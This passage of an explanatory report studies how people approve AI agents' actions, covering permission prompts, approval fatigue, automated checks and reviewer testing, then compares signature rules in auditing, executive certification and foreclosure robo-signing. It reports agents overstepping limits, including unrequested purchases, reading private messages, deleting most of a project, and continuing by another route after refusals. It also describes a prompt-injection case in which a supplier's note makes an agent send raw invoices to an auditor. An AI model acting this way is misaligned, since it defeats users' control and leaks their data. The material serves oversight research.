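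The other evidence is less encouraging. After their number task, Peer and colleagues asked people which of six quotations had appeared in the promise they had made. Of those who had only read and agreed to the promise, 69.4% scored above zero, compared with 64% of those who had also signed it. On a stricter measure, the shares were 29.9% without signing and 19% with it. Signing may have drawn a little attention away from the text. Among people who had to copy out the promise without signing it, 95.3% scored above zero.

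A payment system could use the same idea by asking the approver to type the payee and amount before signing. That would at least make them look at both, though they might copy a wrong account number without noticing the error. The system would also need to require typing for approvals, since *Bias in the Loop* found that people accepted more errors when they had to type something to reject a figure.

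## People approving AI agents' actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented a plan for a whole task, they rejected 39% of the plans. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

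### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Most of what a programming agent does is harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of it. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, someone who refused exactly those ten would have an approval rate of 99.9%. Two people who each refused 300 prompts would both have an approval rate of 97%, however well they chose. One might refuse all ten harmful prompts, plus 290 that would have wasted time or taken the work in the wrong direction, while the other refuses at random and probably stops none of the harmful ones.

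The rejected plans are also inconclusive. People may reject a plan because they want a different design, and rejecting it takes only a sentence or two of feedback. They probably read the plans they rejected, but the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they approved.

Users' settings are better evidence that many people have stopped reviewing some actions. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow the agent to run any Python or JavaScript program, which lets it do almost anything. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. Turning prompts off can be sensible if the agent is working in an isolated copy of a project where it can do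 no damage, but it also means that users can't catch mistakes through the prompts.

### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people catch harmful requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run sessions in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

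Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews each risky action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a company stopped every command that either the automated check or the testers blocked, it would stop 943 commands, compared with 937 using the automated check alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, so in this study a human approver added almost nothing.

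Anthropic published this result in an article announcing that the automated check would become the default, and it had an interest in the check doing well. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have approved commands that they would refuse on their own computers. Nobody signed anything, expected to explain an approval or faced consequences for a bad one. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

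The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't tell how much their refusals reflect care and how much they reflect a general reluctance to approve commands. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, about the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8. In the earlier table, the hypothetical signers who read their requests had a d′ of 2.3 or more.

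Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least from the start. Testers may also have become less willing to refuse any command, even if they could still recognize a dangerous one.

The automated check makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

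Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and people may have kept manual approval because they were working on something more dangerous.

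### Rules that ask again

In Yan's 113-person experiment, described in the first section, the standing-rules group set limits in advance. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The simulated day consisted of email, travel and shopping, and the seven overreaching actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

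| | Approved each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for the particular actions and their order. Standing rules blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

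Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People with standing rules approved more of what they were asked about, perhaps partly because those most opposed to an action had chosen "never" and so weren't asked. That can't explain the whole difference. Even if we count every overreaching action that didn't reach a prompt as a refusal, this group still approved 54% of overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already filtered out the worst requests, or thought of "ask" as a protection in itself. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

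In automated review, the model allowed eight of the required actions by itself and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. People then approved 46% of the actions that went too far. Claude Code's automated check normally blocks a risky action instead and leaves the agent to look for another way, so a tired user has fewer chances to approve it.

People did much better in this study than the testers did in Anthropic's. Those asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and let 94% of the required actions through, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. But the requests were in plain language and concerned everyday matters, more than a third of them went too far, and the study took only about 11 minutes. Overreach also isn't always harmful. Someone might reasonably be glad of the $12 travel insurance the assistant proposed, even if they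 hadn't asked for it.

Two other limits are that no real money or data was at stake and that not everyone was assigned to groups at random. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group later and separately, to make up the numbers. The gap was similar, at 25 points, among the people recruited before then.

A limit in a mandate therefore protects the principal only if it settles in advance whether the agent may act. A mandate that says "ask me before spending money" postpones the decision until the agent is waiting and the purchase looks useful. Racioppi's "confirm" class, described earlier, would have the same weakness if people put most actions in it. In Yan's experiment, "allow" and "never" rules together settled 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31 of them (67%), while participants who were asked refused only 33%. The people who chose firm rules may have been stricter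 to begin with, so this doesn't prove that firm rules would have helped everyone.

The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required, because three of the four categories mixed actions the user wanted with ones they hadn't requested. Spending, for example, covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass. A rule with a payee and an amount would separate the two. Coarse categories weren't the only problem, though. Every action involving private information was an overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking anything the task required, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

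Participants also approved some actions that they had told Yan beforehand the assistant should never take. Prompts later came up for 56 of these overreaching actions, and participants approved 24. They felt just as much in control as the other groups did.

### How experienced users decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* shows that many software practitioners choose when to pay close attention to an agent's permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about these requests. Among those 107 people, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain more privileges.

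This is a reasonable way to handle a long queue, and another reason a high approval rate needn't mean people never look. But approvers have to notice that a request is unusual before they give it more attention, and most of Anthropic's testers evidently didn't. A third of the survey's respondents also said they had become less careful over time. The true share may well be higher, since people are often slow to notice or admit this. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything."

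Refusing a request may not accomplish much either. Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still complying with the refusals. A refusal applies to one action, so people also need a way to rule out a whole approach.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work and review the result. They also use shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They knew that the automated tests covered only basic functions, but when faulty code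 passed those tests, they missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught such a fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed one. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the fault, so we can't conclude that making people wait would help them find more faults.

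### When approval goes wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. It found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Some cases involved both.

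One of the uninformative prompts came from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it afterwards. It also included an option to allow the editing command without asking in future, so a user tired of reading such lines could authorize many later edits with one keystroke. In another report, a user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

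These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post online about reading a prompt and stopping the agent. The reported failures also have overlapping causes, with the agent's software contributing to 218 of them and errors by the AI model to 168. The reports do show two kinds of human failure. Some people have turned off the prompts and need a reason to check the agent's actions, and others are shown unreadable commands and need better information.

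### Asking less often

The most popular remedy is to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study and users' greater willingness to reject plans are both reasons to try it. But fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. In Yan's experiment, the two groups that saw about ten prompts approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about than the group that saw 18. The session may have been too short for fatigue to set in.

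*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes letting the agent work freely on a protected layer and showing the user all the changes at the end. Nothing reaches the real files until the user accepts it. The researchers built and tested such a system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the system still held the changes back for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user without lowering the agent's success rate.

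This shows that the system can preserve people's chance to refuse, but the tests didn't measure whether they would spot the damage in a long list of changes. The approach also can't undo a payment or a leaked password, so the system still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. Reviewing everything at the end can waste work if an early step was wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* mentions an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps.

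Supervision can help when people have a manageable task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Showing what an action will do

The remedy with the best evidence is changing what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent that is reconciling invoices. The user has told it to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an approver who sees only this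 last step can't tell that it breaks the user's rule.

The researchers assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful. The d′ values in the table come from each group's combined approval rates.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 seconds |
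| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last screen showed a statement that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The screen also showed the instruction and linked the statement to the recorded steps behind it, but it didn't label the transfer as forbidden.

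People with more information refused a few more harmless requests, but the rise in d′ indicates that they also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them the relevant facts. It is uncertain whether explaining the consequence helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

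Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. There were only 12 requests, and half were harmful, which gave people good reason to stay alert. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the shortest one. For someone with two hundred prompts a day, an extra 17 seconds each adds up to nearly an hour, so a company would probably have to reduce the number of prompts before it could use better screens.

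The explanation also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues had separate software record what the agent did and where each file came from, rather than rely on the agent's own account. In tests, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations. If it missed one, the approver might see a reassuring screen and trust it, repeating the automation bias seen in the earlier experiments.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests the simpler step of telling the approver whether an action can be undone, and how. Many of the practitioners in the study already judged requests partly on this basis, but the study did not test whether adding this information would improve their decisions.

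### Testing the reviewers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses them could then take a break, move to other work or get more training. They argue from earlier research on automation and don't test the idea.

Planting errors is one of the best ways to measure how carefully people review, and Anthropic's study is in effect a large example. Assessing an individual reviewer takes longer. If a company plants an error in 1% of prompts, someone who reviews 200 prompts a day will see two planted errors a day. After 50 working days, the company would know that person's detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

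Planted errors might also keep people alert, but the effect may not last. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some of the agent's mistakes were impossible to overlook because they made the automated tests fail. When a hidden fault came in the very next task, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had one correct task in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small and come from different tasks, and the second group had only six people. If the pattern is real, planting a fake invoice would do little to make people check payments more carefully the next day.

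Telling people how they did may work better. Participants caught 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks, and 51% after they saw which of their solutions had failed. Practice could account for some of this improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people learn to satisfy whatever a company measures. Reviewers might learn to recognize the fake invoices without getting better at spotting real fraud.

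### Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary

Most people who use a programming agent review their own requests. They want the work finished, and every refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, as companies often do with large payments.

There is little direct evidence for this. Anthropic's testers had no personal stake in the projects they worked on, yet 86% of them approved the dangerous command. They may still have wanted to finish the job and go home, so having no stake in a project doesn't remove every reason to hurry.

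A separate reviewer may also know less about what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the automated check had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history, but a colleague reading the same words could also wrongly assume that they had. Separate review should work better for payments, where the reviewer can compare an invoice with a purchase order without guessing what anyone meant.

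The company also found that the check performed worse when its input included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, so it removed both from the input. It wanted to keep the agent's arguments from leading to a bad decision. Human reviewers may need similar protection, because an agent can write a persuasive explanation of why its action is safe.

### Adding a signature to the prompt

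If Claude Code asked users to approve each command with a fingerprint that unlocked their signing key, the signatures would record who approved each one. A company could then plant errors and use the record to measure what share of them each person caught.

It is unclear whether signing would make people read more carefully. Anthropic's testers had no reason to fear the consequences of a bad approval, so employees who signed by name and expected to explain themselves might well block more than 13.6%. In the earlier inspection model, a signature would raise q, the chance of being traced and punished, but it wouldn't make an obscure command easier to understand. It would also slow each approval, and users already avoid prompts that take a single keystroke. If a company required a fingerprint two hundred times a day, many people would look for a way to sign once and allow everything.

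For that reason, a signature might be more useful on the rare decision to turn the prompts off. A user who writes a rule allowing any Python program is making a much bigger decision than one who approves a single command, but at present may make it with little thought, out of irritation. A company could require a signature for such rules, with an expiry date and a plain statement of what they permit. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would need the person's attention only occasionally.

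A signed mandate could also help the automated check. Many of the check's misses were errors about what the user had authorized. A mandate with the wording "delete local branches only" would give it a definite limit to enforce, even when the user is tired.

Signatures would not have protected Yan's participants from the overreaching actions they approved. All 133 of those actions would have carried a valid signature, and in the log, the agent would have appeared to act with permission throughout. Anyone who later investigated the lounge pass would have found proof that the user approved it, and might never have asked why the agent proposed it.

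Anthropic's set-up would suit the experiment outlined in the first section, which compares people who click with people who sign. If signing raised the share of testers who blocked the dangerous command from 13.6% to 20%, an experiment with about as many testers as before, split evenly between the two groups, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

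## Signature rules in finance

Financial law has long required people to sign for work that others did. An audit partner signs for a team's checks, a chief executive signs accounts that the finance department prepared, and a bank employee signs court papers that a law firm drafted. Someone who approves an AI agent's payments is in a similar position. Signers in finance can face prison or the end of a career, penalties that experimenters can't threaten their participants with.

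### British audit partners sign their names

An audit firm examines a company's accounts and reports on whether they are reliable. One partner leads the work. In Britain, this partner used to sign the report in the firm's name, but the law has required them to sign in their own name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) examines what changed in the first year of the requirement.

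Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so Carcello and Li looked for signs of it in the accounts, including abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it has received. They arise because a company records a sale when it makes it, even if the customer pays months later. Most accruals are legitimate, but a manager who wants to report a higher profit can record sales early or assume that doubtful customers will pay. For example, a company that reports a profit of £10 million but took in £6 million in cash has £4 million of accruals. If a statistical model of similar companies predicts £3 million, the other £1 million is abnormal. It may come from manipulation, or the company may be unusual.

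Another sign was how often companies met earnings thresholds, such as avoiding a loss or matching analysts' forecasts. If many companies exactly meet a threshold and few fall just short, some have probably adjusted their figures.

In the first year of signatures, abnormal accruals fell significantly and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they express a reservation about part of the accounts. Reported earnings became more informative to investors, and audit fees rose. The results generally held when Carcello and Li compared British companies with similar ones in the US and elsewhere in Europe.

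Some of this could be reluctance rather than care. A nervous partner can issue more qualified reports without checking any better, and can charge more for taking a personal risk. Cunningham and colleagues' study of the American rule describes earlier experiments in which auditors under more pressure to account for themselves judged more cautiously and did more work, but didn't necessarily audit more effectively. Earnings also became more informative, which is better evidence of care, because blanket caution would probably have made the accounts less useful to investors.

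The rule's effect is also hard to isolate because it arrived just after the 2008 financial crisis, when companies' profits and auditors' worries were changing for other reasons. Comparisons with other countries correct for this only if the crisis affected company accounts there in much the same way.

Liu (2017) found that analysts' forecasts for British companies became more accurate and closer to one another after the rule, both for 2008 to 2010 and for 2004 to 2014. The result held when Liu used a control sample. More reliable accounts could explain the greater accuracy, but analysts' forecasts can improve for many reasons over ten years.

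### American partners are only named

The US regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered a similar rule in 2009. The board suggested that "the act of signing itself" would have psychological effects. A large investors' group agreed. The big audit firms replied that partners already guarded their reputations, that signing would expose them to lawsuits, and that readers would wrongly think one person was responsible for a team's work.

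In the PCAOB's *Statement on Concept Release*, one board member asked what problem a signature would solve, since audit partners rarely denied responsibility for their reports. The member also wondered whether partners would be uneasy about signing when an affiliated firm had done part of the audit. If so, the problem might be relying on the affiliate's work in the first place. Similarly, if an employee readily clicks "approve" on an AI agent's payments but doesn't want to sign for them, the problem may be relying on the agent.

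After six years of argument, the board settled for publishing the partner's name. Under the procedure in the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), the audit firm submits a separate document, Form AP, within 35 days of the audit report's first appearance in a public filing. The form gives the partner's name and a ten-digit identification number. A partner or officer, who need not have led the audit, signs the form for the firm by typing their name. The lead partner still signs the audit report only on the firm's behalf.

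*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) compared the first year of this rule with the year before. Audit quality and fees rose significantly, and auditors finished their reports sooner. But comparing two years can't separate the rule's effect from that of other changes between them, such as changes in the economy.

*What's in a Name? Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group the rule affected with the change in a group it didn't. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

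| Abnormal accruals, as a share of assets | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies whose partners the rule named for the first time | 6.0% | 5.0% | −1.0 points |
| Companies whose partners were already public | 5.5% | 4.6% | −0.9 points |

The first group improved by 1.0 points between the two years, and the second group improved by 0.9 points without any new disclosure, so the estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 0.1 points. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the rule.

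Cunningham and colleagues searched the websites of 1,500 large companies for recordings or transcripts of shareholder meetings, and used the companies that had already identified their audit partner in them as one control group. Another group was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule took effect. They also compared against British companies, whose audit partners had been signing reports for years.

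Without control groups, they too found lower abnormal accruals, a lower predicted risk of misstated accounts, and higher fees in the first year. A third measure of quality, auditors' opinions about companies' internal controls, seemed to get worse. With the two American control groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant change. On the ninth, companies became quicker to recognize bad news in their earnings. Fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already identified their partners, but not compared with the other control groups.

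The researchers also reported a 95% confidence interval for the change in abnormal accruals, relative to companies that had already identified their partners. It ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li's estimate for Britain was a fall of 0.041, more than twice the largest improvement in that range. Naming partners may have helped a little in the US, but probably much less than signing appeared to help in Britain. The researchers also found some evidence of lower abnormal accruals at clients with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, but they made so many comparisons that a few were likely to look significant by chance.

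### Why Britain and America don't settle the question

British partners began to sign and to be publicly identified at the same time, so the British results can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of being named. American partners were named without having to sign, but they already faced regular inspections by the PCAOB and a greater threat of lawsuits than British partners did, which may have left little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues say their data can't show whether they found no improvement for this reason or because the partners didn't sign.

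It is harder to conclude that signing improves audit quality because Dutch partners also have to sign, and a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite detected no substantial change in audit quality there. The laboratory market described earlier, in which signing reduced misreporting beyond the effect of naming, is a more direct test, though its stakes were small. A regulator could run a better test by publishing every partner's name and requiring a randomly chosen half to sign as well.

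Studies over longer periods haven't found a clear improvement in American audits either. John and Liu (2021), in *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?*, compared up to three years before the rule with up to three years after it. Some measures appeared to improve among American companies, but they found no significant effect once they used British companies as a control group. They still think the rule is likely to improve audits and that some gains may be too small to detect.

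It can be hard to tell whether a signature rule has improved audits. Companies sometimes have to restate their accounts to correct an error, and Cunningham and colleagues regard a restatement as clear evidence that an auditor missed something. John and Liu found more restatements in the first year of the rule and suggest that auditors may have become more independent of their clients. Both could be right, since the error belongs to an earlier audit and a later, more careful one may have exposed it. A company that introduced signatures for its AI agent's payments could find it just as hard to interpret a rise in the mistakes its staff reported.

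Naming audit partners also seems to help investors judge a partner's other clients. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson (2024), in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, found that when one client announced a restatement, shares in the partner's other clients returned 0.86 percentage points less than shares in other companies that the announcement affected. The difference was larger when the restatement was more serious. Early studies had found that investors largely ignored the new forms, and Aobdia and colleagues suggest that a name becomes informative only as the partner's record builds up.

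A log of signed approvals could become useful in the same way. One signature shows little about an employee, but a year of them, matched with the payments that went wrong, might show whose approvals need review. The matching has to be fair, though, because even a careful audit can miss a well-hidden error, and investors who sell shares in the audit partner's other clients can't tell whether that happened.

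### Executives certify their accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The PCAOB member recalled that before the act, executives whose companies had accounting problems routinely argued that they hadn't understood their own financial statements. The act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report.

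The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires officers to do more than approve their company's quarterly and annual reports. Under its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains nothing materially false or misleading, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they have designed procedures to bring important information to their attention, recently evaluated those procedures, and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. The SEC left companies to decide how to carry out the review.

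A promise limited to what the signer knows could reward executives for knowing very little. The statements about procedures reduce that advantage, because an executive who has arranged not to hear bad news can't honestly sign them. Companies could do the same with mandates. A manager who lets an agent pay invoices for a year can't know what each payment will be, but can certify that somebody checks a sample every week and reports anything odd. The manager can confirm this before signing, and an investigator can check it later.

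Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets criminal penalties for a false certification under a separate part of the act. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is willful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Both offences require the executive to know that the report falls short, so one who signs a false report without reading it may have committed neither.

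The SEC can bring civil cases over careless certifications, but it has never brought one on that basis alone. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, counted fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 that accused a chief executive or finance chief of breaking the certification rule. The SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the financial years 2023 and 2024 alone. It has apparently brought just one case based only on a knowingly false certification. The rest added the certification to a broader case, usually alleging fraud, and most concerned small companies.

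The SEC's small number of cases could mean that few executives sign carelessly, but Steinberg and Steinberg attribute it to a deliberate policy of sparing the leaders of large companies. If they are right, certification has the weakness that the inspection model predicted. The public can see who signed a public company's accounts, but an executive who reads the SEC's record might still put the chance of punishment for a careless mistake near zero.

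A long prison sentence can worry executives even if the chance of one is tiny. Many companies responded to the act by setting up sub-certifications, in which lower-level managers sign statements about their own areas so that the executives can rely on them.

Sub-certification collects signatures from people who are more likely to know whether the reports are accurate. A regional manager may know that a sale was fictitious when the chief executive cannot tell. But every extra signature also gives the person above a reason not to check. In one experiment, people who knew of a superior's fraud felt less personally responsible for reporting it, and were less inclined to do so, if the superior had signed a sub-certification denying any fraud.

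There is little evidence that certification improved the accounts. In *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, Mastrolia (2009) found that abnormal accruals in quarterly reports fell at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively before the act and rose at companies that had done so least. Mastrolia suggests that the act may restrain the worst offenders most.

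The same pattern could appear without any change in behaviour. Extremely high abnormal accruals often reflect an unusual year as well as questionable accounting, so the company's next figures will tend to be closer to average. Extremely low figures will tend to rise for the same reason. The act also created the PCAOB and tightened other rules at around the same time, so even a real improvement might have little to do with executives' signatures.

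Yeager (2007) reports in *FSU researcher: Certifying financial reports adds no new value* that Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found certification gave investors no new evidence of a company's credibility. Haslem's explanation is that investors had already worked out whose accounts to trust. The finding concerns the value of certification to investors, and executives could still have checked their accounts more carefully without moving the share price.

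### Ten thousand signatures a month

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. Lenders usually prove their case with an affidavit, a written statement that someone with personal knowledge of the loan swears is true. After the housing market collapsed, mortgage companies needed enormous numbers of affidavits, and a few employees signed most of them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

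The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at the mortgage company GMAC. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), taken for a Florida foreclosure case, he estimated that his team brought him about 10,000 documents a month. ProPublica reported that in a Maine case the following June, he put the figure at 6,000 to 8,000, and possibly 10,000.

Someone who handled 10,000 documents a month, working eight hours a day and doing nothing else, would have about one minute for each. Stephan also had another unit to run. Checking each document for ten minutes would have required about ten full-time signers. Before Stephan signed anything, GMAC had effectively decided that nobody would check the documents.

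Stephan said that outside lawyers prepared the documents. His team of 13 checked only that each one named the right company for him to sign on behalf of, and relied on the lawyers for the rest. The documents came to him in bulk, and he relied on his team when he signed them. He also signed as a vice president of MERS, an electronic registry of mortgages, although he had received no pay or training from it and had never visited its offices.

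The safeguards for a sworn signature had also become routine. A notary is supposed to watch the person sign, but Stephan signed first and then took the documents to a notary elsewhere in the department. On one document from March 2009, the notary's date was apparently a day later than his, and he agreed that this was common. The two witnesses on that document were members of his own team and might also have reviewed it. The document carried four people's names, but possibly none of them had checked whether its contents were true.

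Signers at other companies gave similar testimony. In a deposition collected by ProPublica, Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank said she spent no more than 30 seconds on each document and relied on an outside contractor to check them. Herman John Kennerty of Wells Fargo said he checked only the dates. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

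Cottrell's answer shows how a chain of signatures can fail even if everyone in it is sincere, because each person treats the signature below theirs as evidence that somebody checked. When one AI agent hands work to another, the records can form a similar chain, in which every hand-over is valid but nobody has checked the invoice against any other record.

The experiments on honesty suggested that people might check more if the statement they signed described exactly what they had checked. The foreclosure affidavits are a strong reason not to rely on that. They already contained a specific claim, that the signer personally knew the facts, and the signers swore to it under penalty of perjury. After the first few hundred, they presumably stopped paying attention to the words. The statement a company asks people to sign has to describe checks they have time to do.

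Careful reading seemed pointless for two other reasons. Most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, so an affidavit was usually close to the truth even if the signer hadn't read it. Few borrowers contested their cases, so lenders rarely had to produce the signer for questioning. A former assistant at a Florida law firm testified that staff left mistakes uncorrected because they assumed the judge wouldn't notice. The assistant also said that an office manager had so many documents to sign that she taught colleagues to forge her signature. The firm's lawyer denied any misconduct.

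A digital signature would have stopped the colleagues from imitating the manager's handwriting, but she could have lent them her key. A digital signature wouldn't have hindered Stephan, because his signatures were his own and he never denied making them.

The signatures did help expose the practice. Because Stephan's name was on so many documents, lawyers defending borrowers knew whom to question, and his answers in one case raised doubts about thousands of others. With a log of digital signatures, GMAC could have discovered the problem much sooner by counting the entries under his name, which were too many for him to have read the documents. A company with AI agents could run that count every day and stop sending requests to anyone who approves them faster than a person could read them.

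The consequences began in September 2010, when GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states while it reviewed its procedures, and three other large companies soon halted foreclosure sales too (Congressional Research Service, *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems*, 2010). Attorneys general in all 50 states opened investigations, and Ohio's attorney general sued GMAC, its parent company and one of its employees. The companies maintained that the faults were in the paperwork and that they hadn't taken anyone's home wrongly. The Congressional Research Service considered it unclear at the time whether there were more serious errors behind the faulty paperwork, such as a company foreclosing on a loan it didn't own.

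In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it went toward easier terms for borrowers who still had their homes. About $1.5 billion went to borrowers who had already lost theirs, or roughly $1,500 for each one who filed a claim. The most prominent person to go to prison was Lorraine Brown, who had run a document-processing company and organized its staff to sign other people's names on a huge scale. The penalties for robo-signing fell mostly on companies rather than on the people whose names were on the affidavits, while borrowers carried the risk of a false affidavit until somebody challenged it.

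### Signing transactions nobody can read

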